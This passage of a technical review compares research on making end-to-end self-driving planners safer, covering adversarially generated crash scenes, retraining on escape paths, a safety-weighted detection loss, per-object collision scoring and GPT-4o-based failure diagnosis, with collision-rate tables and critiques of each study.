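The planning head keeps the model's original weights. The adapter is a small network that learns to turn true positions into the features the real perception layers would produce. Its training penalises differences between its features and the real ones, and between the resulting path and the real planner's path.

On nuScenes, the copy's paths differed from SparseDrive's by 0.62 metres on average, about as much as SparseDrive's differ from the human driver's. The real planner also collided in 60 to 67 per cent of the cases where a copy predicted a collision, against a base rate of about 1.5 per cent. But the copies missed over 40 per cent of the real planners' collisions, so the generated scenes may leave out some kinds of failure.

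The method then has four steps:

1. Take a recorded scene and steer one vehicle towards the path that the copy plans, within realistic limits on steering and acceleration. Repeat this for different timings and angles, and keep the attack that comes closest to the car.
2. Hold the attacking vehicle's path fixed and compute the escape path that stays furthest from it. Discard the scene if no path can stay 4 metres away after a one-second reaction delay.
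3. Render the scene for all six cameras.
4. Retrain only layers inside the planning head to follow the escape path, mixing in ordinary nuScenes drives.

The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, plus 70 for rendering. Because the copy works from true positions, the search mainly finds planning errors. Before retraining, SparseDrive hit the attacking vehicle in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26.

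### Collisions before and after

Seyam and colleagues tested the retrained models in NeuroNCAP, whose images come from a different renderer. They also retrained each planner on the same number of scenes from other sources. The table shows the collision rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Scenes used for retraining | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovering from the car's own deviations | 23.8% | 34.7% |
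| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Close passes not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Generated against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Generated against this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

These rates give the three kinds of scenario equal weight, so DiffusionDrive's starting rate is higher than its 29.0 per cent over all runs.

Retraining on scenes that targeted the planner removed 56 per cent of SparseDrive's collisions and 49 per cent of DiffusionDrive's. The largest gains were in side scenarios, where DiffusionDrive's detection had been most reliable. Both results support the diagnosis that planning caused many of the crashes. SparseDrive's retraining changed only the planner's output branches, so useful information about the other vehicle had apparently reached the last part of the network.

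DiffusionDrive had missed the other vehicle in only 4.1 per cent of its collisions, yet correcting the planner prevented only about half of them. Some of the remaining collisions may involve a wrong speed or position estimate, and preventing others may take more training than 50 scenes can provide. Frontal scenarios remained the hardest for both models.

The retrained planners could also have become more cautious in general. Removing three sparse-autoencoder features from GTRS raised the same doubt, because collisions and progress fell together. The retrained planners' ordinary driving changed little, however. On nuScenes, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres for SparseDrive and from 0.574 to 0.580 metres for DiffusionDrive, and neither collision rate rose. A planner that braked for everything would have much larger errors. But the retrained planners might still brake or swerve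 whenever a scene looks unusual, which NeuroNCAP doesn't penalise. Rerunning them on the test scenes with the other vehicle removed would show whether they respond to the vehicle itself.

The choice of escape path mattered less than the choice of scenes. Seyam and colleagues used the scripted scenes and changed only the path DiffusionDrive had to learn. The collision rate was 30.8 per cent with their computed escape and 33.1 per cent with always braking as hard as possible. Stopping is usually enough to avoid a collision when there is one other vehicle and no cross traffic.

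DiffusionDrive benefited much more from the scenes found for it than from those found for SparseDrive, which suggests that the two planners had learned different wrong responses. But the search also found different dangers for each planner, mostly cut-ins for DiffusionDrive and a wider mix for SparseDrive. The researchers didn't hold the mix of situations constant, so it may explain part of the advantage.

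### A repair that worked for SparseDrive and not for UniAD

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang published a second test in *CriticalScenes* (November 2026). They reconstructed recorded drives in 3D and moved one of the vehicles into the car's path. They then computed a swerve or stop that would avoid a collision, and retrained SparseDrive and UniAD on 100 such scenes with the perception layers frozen. Unlike Seyam and colleagues, they didn't design the scenes against a particular planner.

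SparseDrive builds its plans from 18 template paths, and the researchers added nine evasive ones. The table shows the share of NeuroNCAP runs that ended in a collision:

| Model | Frontal | Stationary | Side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, templates added but no retraining | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, templates added and retrained | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |
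| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, retrained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |

Giving SparseDrive evasive paths without retraining made it slightly worse, so it also had to learn when to use them. After retraining, SparseDrive's recall for the other vehicle rose only from 93.5 to 96.7 per cent. The detector was frozen, so the rise must come from the different views the car had once it drove differently.

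Theocharous and colleagues reported a much higher collision rate for the original SparseDrive than Seyam and colleagues did. Even after retraining, their version crashed about as often as Seyam and colleagues' original. Both papers give the original model's average error on nuScenes as 0.61 metres, so the model is probably the same and the simulation setup different. The before-and-after comparisons are still useful, but the absolute rates can't be compared across the two studies.

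Ordinary driving also worsened more in the later study. SparseDrive's average error on nuScenes rose from 0.61 to 1.09 metres, and its collision rate at three seconds rose from 0.23 to 0.34 per cent. The researchers chose the version from the second of five rounds of training because it did best in closed loop, which probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new scenarios.

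UniAD learned the examples but didn't become much safer. In 20 dangerous scenes kept out of training, its open-loop error at three seconds fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres, yet its closed-loop collision rate barely changed. Theocharous and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that SparseDrive benefited from separate template paths for evasive manoeuvres, while UniAD had to fit the new behaviour into its existing weights.

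Despite UniAD's result, its planner may still be at fault. In stationary scenarios, the retrained model crashed in 23.1 per cent of runs, compared with 9.6 per cent for Ljungbergh and colleagues' braking rule, which used UniAD's own detections. In frontal and side scenarios the braking rule failed too, so the cause there is less clear.

### Changing the boxes instead

Improving perception can also reduce collisions, even when the model already detects most objects. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) changes the detection loss used to train SparseDrive. The usual loss penalises a box placed one metre too far away about as much as one placed one metre too close, although only the first error makes the gap to the object look larger than it is.

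Their version scores how well a box overlaps the real object and gives more weight to the parts nearest the self-driving car:

weight of a point = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

score = weighted overlap / (weighted area of the object + area of the box outside the object)

Suppose a vehicle occupies the road from 8 to 12 metres ahead. One predicted box covers 7 to 11 metres, and another covers 9 to 13. If we ignore width, both have an ordinary overlap score of 0.60. With α set to 4, the closer box scores 0.72 and the farther one 0.47, so training pushes predicted boxes towards the self-driving car.

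With this loss added, SparseDrive's collision rate on nuScenes fell by nearly 30 per cent, from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent. Its path error hardly changed (0.59 and 0.60 metres), and its standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. The model therefore became safer, as measured by collision rate, without detecting objects better in the usual sense.

The reduction amounts to about two frames in the nuScenes validation set. Liao and colleagues averaged each result over ten training runs, so it is less likely to be due to chance than a result from a single run. But the test was open-loop, and they didn't try the model in staged emergencies.

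This result is compatible with the planner-only repairs, because a box that counts as a detection can still be slightly misplaced. Suppose the box is 1.5 metres too far away and the planner stops 1 metre short of it. The car then hits the vehicle, and either of two changes would prevent the crash:

| Change | Box too far by | Planned gap to the box | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | −0.5 m (collision) |
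| Better box | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| More cautious planner | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 1.0 m |

A planner trained on escape paths with a large clearance could learn to leave this extra room. Its success would show that the planner can compensate for the error in the box.

SparseDrive checks candidate paths against its own forecasts, and this check also becomes stricter when a box moves closer. But Liao and colleagues trained perception and planning together, so the planner's weights changed too. Freezing the planner and changing only the detection loss would show how much of the gain comes from the boxes.

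*AutoDrive-P^3* (2026) also gives some support for training the parts together. It uses reinforcement learning to improve a language-model-based driver that handles perception, prediction and planning in turn. Rewarding only the plan lowered the collision rate at three seconds, and rewarding all three stages improved planning further.

### Scoring the risk from each object

Some newer planners make the link between objects and plans explicit. SafeDrive, which Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, presented in February 2026, starts with 256 template paths and keeps the 128 that look best. For each one, it predicts how every detected object would move if the car followed that path. It then estimates the chance of avoiding each object at each of eight moments over the next four seconds:

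collision score of a path = product of the chances of avoiding object *i* at time *t*, over all objects and times

Suppose a path has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding each of nine vehicles, but only a 30 per cent chance of avoiding a cyclist. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.27, while averaging them gives 0.92. With the product, one dangerous object can therefore give the whole path a bad score, and the separate numbers show which object caused it and when.

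On NAVSIM, SafeDrive had 61 at-fault collisions in 12,146 scenes. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of checking paths for collisions within the same model:

| Collision check | No at-fault collisions | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole scene | 99.2 | 90.9 |
| Remove paths that overlap a forecast position | 99.3 | 91.0 |
| Separate score for each object and time | 99.5 | 91.5 |

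Removing paths that conflict with the forecasts helped very little, as in the similar test on VADv2. Learning a separate risk for each object worked better, perhaps because it can allow for uncertain forecasts. The improvement from 99.2 to 99.5 is about 36 scenes.

Representing the scene as separate objects wasn't enough to produce this gain. With one collision score for the whole scene, an object-based version and a BEV-map version both had a PDM score of 90.9.

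Kim and colleagues also tested whether better perception leads to better plans. They replaced the network that builds the BEV features with a stronger one and trained it with each of two planners:

| Measure | DiffusionDrive's planner | SafeDrive's planner |
|---|---|---|
| PDM score | 88.3 → 88.6 | 89.6 → 91.6 |
| No at-fault collisions | 98.4 → 98.8 | 99.0 → 99.5 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 96.2 → 96.3 | 97.3 → 99.0 |

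They conclude that DiffusionDrive's perception outputs don't directly influence its path, because its overall score hardly rose. The collision results support this less well, because both planners gained about half a point on collisions and SafeDrive's advantage came mainly from staying on the road.

SafeDrive can only score objects it has detected. In one failure, a pedestrian stepped out of a stopped vehicle whose door was already slightly open. SafeDrive planned a path that cleared the vehicle but hit the pedestrian, who wasn't yet visible when it made the plan.

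### Looking along the planned path

VeteranAD connects perception and planning at an earlier stage. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks can now extract scene features reliably, and that the main difficulty is connecting those features to the plan.

Their model starts with 20 template paths. For the first point on each path, it looks up the image and BEV features at that position and attends to nearby objects according to their distance from the point. It adjusts the point, then repeats the process for the next one. The model therefore directly uses each object's distance from the car's future position.

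Replacing this targeted lookup with ordinary attention lowered VeteranAD's PDM score from 90.2 to 87.5 and its no-collision score from 99.1 to 98.5. Processing all the points at once instead of in sequence lowered the PDM score to 88.6. Removing attention to objects lowered it only to 89.4, but the image and BEV features also contain information about those objects.

When Zhang and colleagues added the design to VAD, the collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per cent and the average error from 0.72 to 0.62 metres. This is the clearest comparison with an older planner, although the drop in collisions is again only a few frames. As with AdaptiveAD, the researchers retrained the whole model, so its perception may have changed too. A stricter test would freeze VAD's image and BEV features and train only the new connection to the planner.

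### Asking a language model for the cause

The repairs above depend on researchers' own ideas about what went wrong. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, November 2025) automates this diagnosis with GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o receives video from six cameras with the driving model's detections, forecasts and planned path drawn on top.

GPT-4o first attributes the failure to the foreground, the background or the weather. It then writes a more specific explanation, which the system turns into a request for training data. The system finds recorded scenes that match the request and uses their layouts to generate new videos. It then retrains the whole driving model on the old and new data, and can repeat the process with the failures that remain.

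UniAD's average collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.31 to 0.19 per cent after three rounds. Generating new videos without the analysis of causes left the rate at 0.31 per cent, so choosing which scenes to generate seems to have mattered. Both figures again depend on a small number of frames.

The number of failed scenes fell from 22 to 14. Ma and colleagues report that they corrected 62.5 per cent of failures, but their table shows a net reduction of 36 per cent. It also shows that 10 of the 16 failures from the second round, exactly 62.5 per cent, remained unresolved after the third. The other four failures after the third round were new.

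None of the three categories separates a perception failure from a planning failure. A car that UniAD missed and a car that it detected but didn't plan around would both count as "foreground". The video given to GPT-4o includes the detection boxes, but GPT-4o has no access to the planner's features and doesn't test whether the plan would change without the car.

GPT-4o's explanations can also be plausible but wrong. In one example, it attributes a collision partly to a slippery road that reduced the tyres' grip. But Ma and colleagues count a planned path as a failure if it would come too close to a recorded object. The car never drove that path, so its grip could not have caused the failure. The human experts' reference answer contains the same mistake, so closer agreement with the experts wouldn't show that GPT-4o had found the real cause.
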